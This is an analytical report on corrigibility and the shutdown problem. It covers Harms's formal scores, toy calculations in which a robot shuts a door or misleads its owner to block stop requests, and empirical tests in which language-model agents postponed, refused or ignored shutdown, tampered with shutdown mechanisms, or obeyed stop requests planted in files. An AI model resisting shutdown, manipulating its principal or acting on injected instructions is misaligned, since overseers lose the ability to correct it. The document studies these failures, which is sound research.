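Harms calculates the power score separately for each timestep, treating the values and actions of all the others as part of its environment. He then multiplies empowerment by the similarity factor for each timestep, as before, and averages over all T timesteps:

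average corrigibility(π) = (1/T) × sum over all t of empowerment_t(π) × sim(P(V_t | π), P(V_t | π0))

Every timestep counts equally. Harms finds three faults with the result and thinks any one of them would be a good reason not to call the agent corrigible.

### Old commands keep their weight

If the best way to empower a principal who asked for paperclips is to turn everything within reach into paperclips, the agent will always be inclined to do so, however often the principal says he has changed his mind. Harms isn't sure that this is entirely bad, because a principal who tells the agent to make the world good and later develops a brain tumour can't undo the order. But it also means that the principal can't stop a job after ordering it.

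For example, in a simplified version of the garage job, the owner asks the robot in the evening to clear out the garage, and asks again the next morning. After the first period of work, he tells it to stop. Doing the remaining work scores 20 for each of the two earlier requests, or 40 in total, while stopping scores only 20 for the latest one, so the robot ignores him. He would have to tell it to stop three times before stopping scored higher, and by then it might have finished.

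*Why should corrigible agents favor the present*, a later reply to questions that Harms left open, describes an agent that counts commands in this way. Its principal tells it to buy apples on 364 days in a row. The next day the price of apples soars, so he tells it to buy oranges instead. He has to repeat the new command 364 more times before the agent switches.

Harms's formula measures how much each command affects the outcome, which is more complicated than adding up what the owner wanted at each moment. Suppose the outcome is whether the robot does the last two periods of work. At each of the three moments, the owner is equally likely to say "work" or "stop", regardless of what he says at the other two. As in the one-step example, his power at each moment is 50 if his command decides the outcome and 0 if it makes no difference.

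| Rule the robot follows | Power at the first moment | Power at the second | Power at the third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the first command | 50 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Obey the latest command | 0 | 0 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Obey the majority | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Under majority rule, each command matters only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. This rule still has the highest average, so two old requests for work again override a new request to stop. If the owner nearly always gave the same command, majority rule would lose its advantage, because the other two commands would rarely disagree. But obeying only the first command would still score the same as obeying only the latest, because the average treats old and new commands alike.

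*A structural similarity between two open corrigibility* compares one person at different times to a team of principals. Majority rule is reasonable for a team. Suppose five people vote in turn on whether an agent should do A or B, and the votes are A, A, A, A, B. An agent that treated each vote as a new command would do B only because B's supporter voted last. But if one person says A four times and then B, the agent should probably do B, perhaps after checking. The averaged score treats the garage robot's owner like a team, so his earlier commands still count after he has changed his mind.

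### Staying on for later principals

The average also includes future timesteps, which gives the agent a reason to refuse an order to shut down. Suppose the owner tells the robot to switch itself off permanently, with ten timesteps left at which he could have given it other orders. If the robot obeys, his power is 0 at each of those timesteps. If it ignores him, his power drops by 50 at the current timestep but can stay at 50 at each of the ten later ones, for a total of 500.

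He can't change this by explaining that he is moving to a flat and will never need the robot again, because the score covers every value a future owner might have, regardless of the evidence. This kept the robot from switching itself off too early in the one-step model, but with many timesteps it also keeps the robot from switching off when told to.

Harms adds that the agent might refuse to use up resources in case a later principal wants them. A robot with one roll of rubbish bags left might save it indefinitely.

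Potham and Harms want an agent to preserve itself only to support its principal's control. This robot arguably meets that standard, since it stays on so that its owner can give it orders later. The standard therefore has to specify whether the owner's present or future control matters when obeying his order now would leave him without a robot later.

### Copying a hypothetical replacement

The third fault comes from the similarity factor, which compares what the principal wants with what he would have wanted if the agent had done nothing. This comparison is fairly simple over a short period, but over years it depends on what people would have done with an AI that never did anything. Harms thinks they would probably have switched it off and built another. If the new AI would have gradually changed the principal's values, the real agent scores higher by changing them in the same way.

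Suppose the garage robot's owner would have replaced an idle robot with one that had a 90 per cent chance of persuading him to give up all his possessions. If the real robot leaves his opinions alone, he has only a 10 per cent chance of coming to this view. Harms's suggested measure, exp(−D), gives a similarity factor of about 0.17, so the robot loses more than four-fifths of its score for that timestep, a loss it can recover by persuading him itself.

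The incentive can also reinforce itself. If the hypothetical replacement follows the same formula, it has the same incentive to copy the brainwashing it expects from other AIs, which makes brainwashing more likely in the comparison.

### Giving the present more weight

Harms concludes that he has made a mistake somewhere and suggests giving most of the weight to the present. The formula then needs a way to identify the present, because a policy covers every situation the agent might meet, at any time, and doesn't specify which time is the present.

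Harms solves this by dividing the policy into sub-policies, one for each of the agent's actions. Each sub-policy is a table that lists what to do for every possible observation, and all the tables must be identical. The agent can still behave differently on different days if its observations differ. For example, it could say "late" if it can see what it did on Monday, and "early" if it can't. But if it can't distinguish Tuesday from Monday, it must choose its action in the same way on both days.

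This requires the agent to have the same sensors and the same possible actions at every timestep. Harms considers the restriction reasonable, because a real machine has to work out the time from clocks and memories. The averaged score allowed a different rule for each timestep, as though the machine were told the current timestep.

The agent now has a belief about what time it is, and Harms uses this belief in place of the equal weights:

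score(π) = sum over all t of P(now is t) × empowerment_t(π) × sim(P(V_t | π), P(V_t | π0))

As the agent becomes more certain about what time it is, it gives less weight to other timesteps. In the limit, it serves only the principal's current values, as expressed by his current actions. The agent acts twice in each timestep, once before the principal acts and once after, so it also needs a belief about which of the two actions it is taking.

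The robot's obedience depends on how well it can tell the time. In the simplified garage example, suppose it is 90 per cent sure that it is at the moment when the owner says "stop", and gives each of the two earlier moments 5 per cent. Stopping now scores 18 and carrying on scores 2, so it stops. It has little reason to stay on for later owners, because it gives their moments almost no weight. But if its clock failed and it became less than 50 per cent sure that the present moment was the latest of the three, it would go back to work.

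For the propagandist, Harms suggested comparing the agent with one that does nothing for only a moment. This comparison would also deal with the brainwashing, because nobody would have time to build a replacement.

He suspects that serving only the present may go too far, and suggests two variants:

- The designers could spread some weight over nearby moments. Harms hopes that this might lead the agent to check with its principal, but he calls this wishful thinking.
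- The agent could mainly empower the present principal while losing points for manipulating past or future ones. He hopes that this might also keep it from affecting more of the world than its task requires, and again calls the hope wishful.

The first variant counts only today's values, so its similarity factor does little to protect tomorrow's. The second variant addresses this gap. In a discussion with a reader, Harms imagined that on Monday he wants to be someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thinks a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified. An agent that served only Monday's wishes might treat Tuesday's wishes as something to improve.

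Harms describes all this as a starting point. He doesn't say how much weight nearby moments should get or how large the penalty should be, and he is unsure whether his treatment of time is philosophically coherent.

*Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* applies a similar idea from philosophy, Richard Pettigrew's 2019 theory of choices that may change what a person wants. Pettigrew recommends maximising a weighted average of the person's present and future utilities. His theory concerns changes in the chooser's own desires, whereas Harms's agent has to weigh somebody else's changing desires. In both cases, the result depends heavily on the weights.

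### Commands that outlast the moment

An agent that literally served only the present principal would be useless. As *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* points out, every command takes time to arrive, so the agent only ever hears from a past principal. Even if "the present" lasted long enough for the principal to say a whole sentence, the agent would drop the task 30 seconds later.

The agent could assume that its principal still wants what he asked for, but then it would be acting on a guess about his wishes. If it found better evidence of them than his commands, it might stop following the commands, which is the problem of fully updated deference. Harms's formula is less vulnerable to this because it scores the effect of the principal's actions, but it must still account for how an action from this morning can guide the agent this afternoon.

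The obvious rule is that each command stands until a later one contradicts it. If somebody says on Monday to keep the house clean all week and on Tuesday to cook dinner, the agent should cook and then clean up. Similarly, in law, a later statute repeals an earlier one that conflicts with it. One justification is that only the later legislature can know about both laws. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* argues that this justification is incomplete, because a past principal can foresee that somebody may later give a conflicting order.

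Its tentative answer is that corrigibility requires only that the principal keep the ability to correct the agent, so the newest command need not take effect at once. A corrigible agent could wait a millisecond before obeying, but not billions of years. An agent that always ranks earlier commands above later ones isn't corrigible either. The essay leaves open how long a delay is too long. For a shutdown request in the middle of a task, the delay has to be much shorter than the time the remaining work would take. If the garage robot waited a day before obeying, it would clear the whole garage first.

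### Serving today's owner for ever

Another objection, raised by a reader in 2025, is that an agent that cares only about the present might rewrite itself today so that it would still serve today's principal tomorrow. Hudson observes that changing an agent's goal is equivalent to shutting the agent down and replacing it with a different one. An agent whose goal changes with the date would in effect be replaced every day, and it might try to prevent this.

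The reader thought the design failed either way. If the agent cared about today's task until the task was done, it could have a reason to prevent changes to that task. If it cared only about today, it might plan poorly for the long term and might still rewrite itself.

In his reply, Harms treated each day as one timestep. On 6 November, the agent might reason that tomorrow it will serve the principal of 7 November, and that it should prevent this change. Harms thought a corrigible agent would not behave this way. It would point out the issue as a possible flaw if its principal didn't know about it. If the principal already knew, the agent would leave the design as it was, since the principal could change it himself.

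Harms then reasoned that if the formula counts only today, everything that happens later belongs to the domain, including the agent's behaviour tomorrow. The agent therefore chooses its future behaviour in response to what today's command conveys. Harms thinks the agent will rewrite itself to serve the principal above all his future selves if the command conveys that he wants this, but not if it conveys that he wants the agent to respond to his future self.

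An ordinary order such as "make paperclips" mentions neither possibility, so the result depends on the values of the hypothetical people who might have given it. Harms conceded that there is a problem if nearly all of these people value only paperclips.

The garage robot would have to make the same judgement about "clear out the garage". Suppose two kinds of people might say this. The first kind wants the garage cleared whatever he says later, and the second wants to be able to change his mind. As before, there is an even chance of a later request to stop, the remaining work is worth 20 to the first kind, and stopping on request is worth 20 to the second. If the robot makes itself unable to hear later orders, the first kind gains 10 on average and the second loses 10. A robot that does what is best for speakers on average will therefore make itself unable to hear later orders if more than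 half of them are of the first kind.

The designers choose the distribution of values, so the robot's decision depends on their choice as well as on its actual owner. Harms's preference for simple values seems to make the problem worse, because wanting a clear garage is simpler than wanting a clear garage unless you change your mind.

Hudson's transformed robot can receive its reward before it acts, which avoids the incentive to control what its future self does. Harms's score includes the later outcome, so the agent can still gain from that control.

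An owner might also tell the robot to ignore all his later orders. Harms thinks a corrigible agent should ultimately obey commands that make it less corrigible, but he isn't sure his formula captures this. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* leaves open whether obeying such a command is corrigible. But it says an agent is clearly incorrigible if it serves its principal as he was at one fixed moment, because nobody could shut it down unless the principal had provided for that at the time.

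## A task, then a shutdown request the agent may block

Towards_Keeperhood, the reader who asked whether the agent would rewrite itself, then asked Harms about a more ordinary case. The reader wants to give an AI a task, tell it to shut down while it is working, and have it shut down. But if the AI scores higher by fulfilling the values it inferred from the first command, it may act before the shutdown command to keep the principal from giving it. The reader suspected that Harms's formula would need a different form to cover this case.

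Harms started a reply, which he said was "turning into a long thing full of math". While working through a toy problem for this reader, he found the sign error, which was in the single-command version the reader had just accepted. The essay in which Harms gave up the formula doesn't return to shutdown in the middle of a task. A commenter there, apparently the same reader, still wanted his rough view of the "original question", and no fuller answer seems to have appeared since.

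### Obeying later and blocking now

The calculations below extend the garage example and, like that example, are original to this report. Suppose the robot serves only its owner's present wishes, as Harms suggested, and always knows what time it is. In the morning the owner tells it to clear out the garage. There is a 50% chance that he will tell it to stop after the first period. If the robot hears him, it stops, because that is his present wish.

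During the first period, however, he wants a clear garage, and the robot judges everything that happens later by that wish. The robot can predict that it will obey a request to stop, so leaving the door open is worth 20 and shutting it is worth 28. It therefore shuts the door. It does this because it is obedient, since a robot that planned to ignore him would gain nothing by not hearing him.

The robot that averages over all the owner's commands is in that position. If he has asked it to work twice and then asks it to stop once, it would carry on even if it heard him. It expects 30 with the door open and 28 with the door shut, so it leaves the door open and ignores him. It has a reason to shut the door only if he might say "stop" often enough to outweigh the earlier requests. Its owner at least finds out immediately that it is ignoring him, while the other robot's owner may think it hasn't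 heard.

The robot that serves the present therefore meets Thorstad's requirement to shut down on request, but fails his requirement not to prevent requests.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same incentive in agents whose reward function can change. At each timestep, such an agent plans for its current reward function. In one example, it carries rocks to a goal area for several timesteps, then removes them to make room for diamonds because its reward function has changed. The paper treats the agent at each timestep as a separate player in a game. If the earlier player foresees the change, it gains by preserving its reward function, because the later player will then keep working toward the same goal.

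A robot that didn't foresee its goal changing would leave the door open, expecting 30 that way and 28 with the door shut. But, like Holtman's agent, it would plan as though it were sure to finish.

### Who would have given the first command

When the reader asked about self-rewriting, Harms replied that the result depends on who might have given the command. We can test this idea on the garage door example. Suppose a share q of the people who would say "clear out the garage" want the work done no matter what happens or what they say later. The rest want to be able to change their minds. If they want the robot to stop and it carries on, they value the last two periods of work at −20 instead of +20. Both kinds of people are equally likely to ask it to stop.

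If nobody would have asked, blocking leaves a value of 28. If somebody would have asked, blocking leaves 28 for the first kind of person and 10 − 20 − 2, or −12, for the second. The averages are:

- Leave the request alone: 20
- Block it: 8 + 20q

The robot therefore blocks the request when q is above 0.6. If it lost nothing by shutting the door, it would block when q was above 1/2, the threshold from the self-rewriting example. With the 2-unit loss, if a request has probability p, the robot blocks when q is above 1/2 + 1/(20p). It never blocks if p is 0.1 or less, because the request is then too unlikely to justify the loss.

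The answer also depends on how much the second kind of person minds the unwanted work. Harms scales every set of values to the same range, from −100 to 100, so that values with a wider range don't count for more. This limits how strongly anyone can object. Even if unwanted work leads to the worst possible outcome, −100, blocking is worth −36 + 64q, and the robot still blocks when q is above 0.875.

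It is less obvious why people who want the work at any cost would ask the robot to stop. Suppose they ask only 10 per cent of the time, while the others ask 50 per cent of the time. Blocking then gains nothing, even when q is 1. The robot has a reason to block requests only if it expects a fair number of them to go against the values behind the first command.

Such a request could be a mistake. The owner may still want a clear garage and say "stop" because he is tired. But the robot can't tell this just by watching him. *The Veto Variable* points out that nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational the person is from behaviour without further assumptions. The same two commands could come from an owner who always wanted to be able to stop the job or from one who wanted it finished and then lost his nerve.

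The owner could also have changed his mind by the afternoon. In the morning, the robot serves only what the owner wants at that time, so his sincere wish in the afternoon counts only if he would have wanted it to that morning. Harms's answer therefore shifts the problem to the designers' choice of q, which his preference for simple values would probably make larger.

### Reading "unless I say stop" into every command

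The designers could settle the matter by having the robot treat every command as if it ended with "unless I say stop". All speakers then count as the second kind, so q is 0 and blocking is worth 8.

Benavoli and colleagues model something similar. Every act has two parts, a task part and an instruction on whether the robot should shut down. The robot can override the instruction by blocking a shutdown or causing one. Benavoli and colleagues require that neither override ever be the robot's best choice. This covers a robot that interferes with an instruction its principal has already chosen, whereas the robot in the garage acts before the owner has chosen one.

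The added words can mean at least three things. In the table, each kind of interference subtracts 2 units, and work that violates the clause is worth −20.

| What the clause means | Leave the request alone | Shut the door | Mislead the owner so that he never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if you hear me say so | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Stop if I say so, even if you don't hear me | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Stop if I would have said so without your interference | 20 | 8 | 8 |

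Under the first meaning, a robot that doesn't hear him because it is behind a closed door has done nothing wrong. The second gives the robot a reason to listen but still allows it to tell him that everything in the garage is rubbish. Only the third covers both kinds of interference.

The third meaning requires the robot to know what he would have said in a world where it hadn't interfered, so the designers have to specify that world. If the robot finds letters in a box and doesn't mention them, someone must decide whether its silence counts as interference. Carey and Everitt faced a similar difficulty when they required the principal to be vigilant.

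If every command contains the clause, the owner also can't tell the robot in advance to ignore a later request to stop. He may want to do this because he knows he will lose his nerve when he sees his mother's armchair go.

### Giving the later owner a vote

Harms suggested spreading some weight over nearby moments. In the first period, the robot could give weight 1 − w to the present owner and w to the owner as he will be after that period. In the worst case, the present owner wants the work done no matter what and values blocking the shutdown request at 28. The later owner, who may want the robot to stop, values blocking it at 8. Both value leaving the request alone at 20.

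The weighted value of blocking is 28 − 20w, so the robot leaves the door open if w is above 0.4. Giving weight to the later owner has the same effect as raising the share of people who want to be able to change their minds.

But the robot must also obey when the request arrives. If the owner tells it to switch itself off permanently, obeying leaves all his later selves without a robot. As in the earlier example, suppose his power is worth 50 whenever the robot responds to him. Obeying scores 50 × (1 − w) and refusing to obey to serve his later selves scores 50 × w, so the robot obeys only if w is below 0.5.

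The same weighting therefore works at both moments only if w is between 0.4 and 0.5. That range exists only because the robot loses 2 units by shutting the door. If it lost nothing, w would have to be above 0.5 for the robot to leave the door open and below 0.5 for it to switch itself off.

Another difficulty arises if the robot can spend 2 units to persuade the owner never to want to stop the job. Both the present and the later owner then value the result at 28, so the weighted score is also 28 whatever their weights. Harms's similarity factor is supposed to discourage this. If persuasion cuts the chance that the owner wants to stop from one half to almost zero, Harms's suggested measure gives a factor of about 0.5. With w at 0.45, and the factor applied to the later owner's share, persuasion scores 15.4 + 6.3 = 21.7, which is still more than the 20 the robot gets by leaving him alone.

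### Compensating for an inferred goal

The robot could also receive compensation for the work it inferred from the first command and never finished. In Hudson's version, the robot predicts what each action would be worth if it were free to refuse later changes. If it would carry on after a request, leaving the door open is worth 10 + 20q and shutting it is worth 8 + 20q. If q is below one half, the robot would rather stop when asked, so leaving the door open is worth 20. Leaving it open is better by at least 2 units in both cases, so the designers don't need to know q.

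A request may also arrive partway through a single action, for example while the robot is carrying a wardrobe. Hudson calls a goal interruptible if it is corrigible and the possibility that a request will cut an action short never changes which actions are best. His transformed goal qualifies because the robot can receive its reward before it acts. But this also means the robot takes no precautions against interruption, so it will choose to carry the wardrobe down the stairs even if the owner is likely to stop it halfway.

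Compensation also removes the robot's incentive to seek correction. Suppose the owner says "stop, I only meant the left side". A robot that was simply trying to serve him would do better by hearing this, because it had been about to waste two periods. A compensated robot receives credit for those two periods, so it has no reason to prefer hearing him, though it still responds to the correction if it does.

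Another formula removes at least one fault of the 2015 compensation. A reader of a later proposal attributes it to an old comment by Nate Soares. Write U_N for the task utility and U_S for the shutdown utility, as before:

- If no request comes: U_N + E[U_S | do(request)]
- If a request comes: U_S + E[U_N | do(no request)]

Because of the "do", the robot learns nothing from how the request came about. Whatever happens, its total adds how well it would do under each instruction, with no minus sign, so it prepares for both. In the hoist example, the version with a stop function scores 29.9 + 0 and the version without one scores 30 − 1,000, so the robot now includes the stop function. It still gives both instructions the same weight however likely they are, and it has no particular reason to keep its owner informed.

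The same discussion includes an unresolved argument about Holtman's compensation for longer tasks. John Wentworth, who co-wrote the proposal, thinks Holtman's agent will build successors that resist shutdown, because until shutdown is requested, the agent plans as though it will pursue its task forever. A defender, citing Holtman's simulation, replied that the basic agent is indifferent to whether its successors can be stopped, and that the version with a penalty prefers successors that can be.

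In a test Wentworth proposed, the agent's only choice is whether to build a machine that makes petrol cars forever or one that switches to electric cars when people press the button. With Holtman's rewards, compensation raises the agent's total after the press to what the cars would earn under the original task, which is 2 per timestep for the first machine and 1 for the second. So Wentworth is right that the basic agent isn't indifferent and will build the machine that ignores the button. But that machine would earn −2 per timestep under the shutdown reward, which should trigger the penalty, so a large enough penalty changes the choice.

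Holtman also proves that his agent has an incentive to preserve the shutdown reward in its own reward function. This proof covers a narrower choice, between an action that alters the shutdown reward and an otherwise equivalent one that doesn't. It assumes the altered agent would be corrigible too, so it doesn't settle the argument about machines.

### A subagent for every sequence of instructions

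In the simplest version of Wentworth and David Lorell's own proposal, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, there is one chance to press a button, and the agent contains two subagents. One has the goal of doing the task and the other has the goal of shutting down. If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead, such as doing nothing.

Each subagent also plans under a different assumption about the button:

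- The worker maximises E[task utility | do(no request), observations].
- The stopper maximises E[shutdown utility | do(request), observations].

In the garage example, the worker subagent plans as though no shutdown request will come, whatever the robot does. It gets 30 with the door open and 28 with it shut, so it has no reason to shut the door. The stopper subagent plans as though the request is certain, so it has no reason to bring one about. Each is willing to give up all control in the case it treats as impossible. Once the owner requests shutdown or stays silent, the subagent whose assumption was correct takes control.

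Before then, every action has to be at least as good as the default for both subagents. The stopper can therefore veto a second machine that would keep working after a request, or a plan that leaves the drive covered in furniture. Because both subagents treat the request as having no cause, neither wants to build the arm that presses the button after tails.

Two subagents aren't enough for a longer task. If no request came after the first period, the worker would take control permanently, and the owner couldn't stop it after the second period. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest one subagent for each moment when the first request might come, and one for the case in which it never does, so the garage robot would need three. To cover instructions in general, they suggest a subagent for every possible sequence of instructions, each with its own utility function. One subagent would be for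 "clear the garage, then stop" and another for "clear the garage, then wash the car".

This deals with the second command, because the subagent for "clear the garage, then stop" can already veto actions during the first period. But the number of subagents grows quickly, since there is one for each sequence of instructions. Three possible instructions at each of three moments give 27 sequences, and ten moments give 59,049. A reader objected that even a small chance of a veto from each subagent would make at least one veto almost certain. If each of the 27 independently vetoed 1 per cent of actions, the robot would fall back on its default about 24 per cent of the time. The problem is smaller when the only instruction is "stop", because each extra moment then adds only one subagent, and subagents for neighbouring moments have similar goals.

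A designer also has to write all the utility functions. If the default is to do nothing and the stopper is content with that, it will veto any work. Its utility function must value some outcome above idleness, which the worker can offer in return for its consent. A reader raised a related worry about investment. Suppose an action loses 1 unit now and earns 10 in every later timestep. A subagent that is certain of an early shutdown expects only the loss, so it vetoes the action. Wentworth replied that this depends on the subagent's utility function, which needn't count lost work as a loss.

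The subagents falsely assume that the request is unrelated to anything the owner does, so they will bet heavily on this and lose to anyone with more accurate beliefs. One suggested remedy is to add another subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about winning these internal bets. It isn't clear whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the request.

What the robot protects depends on where the designers apply the "do". If they apply it to the owner's words, the stopper is certain that he will say "stop" and wants the robot to hear him, so it vetoes shutting the door. If they apply it to the signal inside the robot, both subagents expect the signal to arrive by itself, so neither cares whether the door is shut. A critic adds that in the second case the subagents might copy the robot without the part that carries the signal.

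Neither choice protects the owner. The subagents' objectives favor an accurate reading of the button but give no weight to whether a person can reach it. One reader thinks they would readily lock it in a vault surrounded by sensors, with no people inside. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent wouldn't particularly care if its actions killed its operators as a side effect.

### When interfering also helps the task

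So far, shutting the door has lost the robot 2 units. The repairs differ more when interfering helps with the task. Suppose that a closed door keeps out a draught and adds 1 unit overall, or that telling the owner that everything is rubbish saves the robot 1 unit of sorting. Suppose again the worst case, in which everyone who would give the first command wants the work done no matter what.

The comparison also includes Nayebi's approach, which ranks both access to the off switch and truthfulness above the task. For the subagents, the "do" applies to the owner's words.

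| Repair | Shutting the door costs 2 | Shutting the door gains 1 | Misleading the owner gains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shuts it | Shuts it | Misleads him |
| "Unless I would have said stop" | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Doesn't mislead him |
| Weight of 0.45 on the later owner | Leaves it open | Shuts it | Misleads him |
| Compensation | Leaves it open | Shuts it | Misleads him |
| Subagents | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Misleads him |
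| Access to the switch ranked first | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Misleads him if it can do so truthfully |

Thornley has suggested combining his approach with Harms's. The agent would have no preference about how long it runs, and among trajectories of the same length it would prefer the ones where it is corrigible in Harms's sense. This would give designers two safeguards, but the first has the same limits as compensation when there is a draught, and the second still lacks a working formula.

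The clause about what the owner would have said does best in the table, but only if the robot can't predict him well. Suppose the robot shuts the door against the draught and stops whenever it predicts he is asking it to. It loses 20 units for each wrong prediction, because it either abandons work he wants or does work he doesn't. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, it loses an average of 1 unit through mistakes, exactly what it gains by closing the door. If it is right more often, it shuts the door and relies on its own judgement of when he wants it to stop.

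## Testing agents with a shutdown request during a task

The repaired garage robots differ in when they shut the door, but each stops if it hears the owner tell it to, so a test that consists only of shouting "stop" would not distinguish them. Researchers have begun to interrupt language models partway through software tasks, and how much they learn depends on what they vary between tests.

Testing a shutdown request at only one point in a task can miss a fault that appears at another point. For example, a fixed payment of 20 units is the right size for the garage robot after one period of work but too large after two. Testers also need to vary the amount of work left separately from the time of the request, because unfinished work gives the robot a reason to carry on. They could interrupt two robots after one period of work, one with two periods left and the other with ten.

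Who sends the shutdown request matters because a corrigible agent accepts correction from its principal. A robot that stops for any passer-by is no more corrigible than one that stops only for its owner, and a burglar could stop it too. To test whether an agent blocks or causes a request, testers must also give it some sign that a request may come and some way to influence whether it does. Otherwise the agent can only obey or ignore the request.

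### Requests inserted into recorded work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off a recording of an agent's work at some point, insert a shutdown request and ask a language model for the next reply. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It can also check the request's digital signature first, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. The test doesn't carry out any further work the model proposes.

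The recordings come from three datasets. SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to real software, Terminal-Bench 2 of jobs at a command line, and SWE-chat of sessions in which developers worked with a coding assistant. Biyani and colleagues drew 50 tasks or sessions from each and tested seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B. They used six kinds of request:

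- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a system failure elsewhere that needs the computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- cancellation of the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95 per cent of its token budget, the amount of text it may process

With ten interruption points for each combination, the design called for 63,000 tests. Averaged over all models and requests, the results were:

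| Dataset | Stopped | Postponed, refused or kept working | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Biyani and colleagues call the middle column non-compliance. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen on Terminal-Bench. The last column, which consists largely of empty or malformed replies, also affects how safe a model looks. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies but stopped only 93.9 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek had a non-compliance rate of 8.5 per cent and stopped only 71.5 per cent of the time. We can infer little from a garbled reply about what the model was trying to do, but the agent is still running when the operator needs it to stop.

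Some models carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. In SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after a successful signature check. In one test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the non-compliant replies by the reason given. In 25.8 per cent of those from SWE-chat, the model put the task first. In another 18.5 per cent, the model accepted the request in words but chose the command for postponing, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the commands than resistance.

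### Early and late interruptions

On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 per cent in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5 per cent just after the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. In SWE-chat, it hardly changed. If unfinished work made models carry on, one might instead expect them to resist most at the start, when the most work remains.

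These figures don't settle the matter, because a position in the recording doesn't measure how much work remains. The garage robot earns 10 units in every period, so it loses less the later it stops. A software repair may be worth nothing until somebody submits it, in which case stopping just before the end loses everything. The rise on SWE-bench fits the second case, and more of the late replies said the work was nearly finished. Qwen's decline on Terminal-Bench, from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, occurred for a different reason, because Qwen was much more likely to dismiss early requests as suspicious than late ones.

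A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how much each transcript looked like a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98, while SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the average of 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. The tested models may have rated the transcripts differently from the two judges.

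### Requests from the wrong sender

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller test in which requests arrived as plain text. They counted every reply other than a stop as non-compliance in that test, so the fairest comparison is between the shares of replies that failed to stop. On Terminal-Bench, this share was lower with signatures than without them for Qwen (26.1 per cent against 47.5) and Fable 5 (6.1 against 23.0), but higher for DeepSeek (28.5 against 6.7).

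They also hid an unsigned request to stop in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response was to carry on. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok in 15, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none. A tester who used only genuine requests would have ranked Gemini well above Qwen. But if an agent stops whenever it reads the word "terminate", anyone who can edit a file it reads can stop it, which a principal would not want.

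### A halt during a server health check

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, interrupted agents working on a live server. Each agent had to use commands of its own choosing to report the server's disk usage, memory, load and busiest processes, and then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that it should issue no further commands. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. A control group did the same job without the halt notice.

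The agents were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both older than the models in ShutdownMod. The results, with the two models and both moments combined, were:

| Condition | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Halt in the command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Halt in the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| No halt | All 20 finished the job | – |

After a request to halt, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. The channel that carried the request affected whether they mentioned it, but not whether they stopped.

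Munirathinam then repeated the test, placing the halt request in the command output after the second command. GPT-4o-mini again never stopped in 20 runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20, and it finished the job in all 10 runs that had no halt request. The earlier result therefore doesn't hold for language models in general.

In another test from the same report, the server asked agents to leave before they started. GPT-4o-mini left in all 20 attempts, though it never stopped in the middle of a job. Munirathinam concludes that such requests are less effective once an agent is at work. Gemini's results suggest the opposite, since it left in only 11 of 20 attempts at the start. The tasks and notices differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to a general rule about timing.

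The health check has only about four steps, so it can't show how agents respond when a lot of work remains. The scoring also doesn't distinguish an agent that runs two harmless commands and then reports the halt from one that means to defy the halt. Munirathinam counts both as failures because the notice is a request to stop immediately. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* would allow some delay but doesn't settle how much.

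Munirathinam counts an agent as failing if it ignores an unsigned halt request in a command's output, while Biyani and colleagues count an agent as failing if it obeys an unsigned request in a file. Both judgements can be right, because the operator sent the first message but not the second. But an agent that reads only the text and can't check who sent it can't reliably pass both tests.

Munirathinam also tried a program that watches the agent's tools for a halt notice and ends the run as soon as one appears. It stopped six models in all 120 attempts. Without it, the same models stopped in 28 of 120. This result follows from how the program works. The program may be what an operator needs in practice, but it doesn't change the agent's own reasons, and it works only if someone sends a halt notice.

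### Finishing the task or staying on

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), whose experiments Biyani and colleagues discuss, found that some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal, rather than to an instinct for survival. The model stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

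Thorstad adds that the resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them. An agent trying to survive should have resisted more. Still, the result doesn't rule out a weaker motive. A model might see that staying on would be useful but give explicit instructions more weight. Clear instructions would then hide the motive without removing it.

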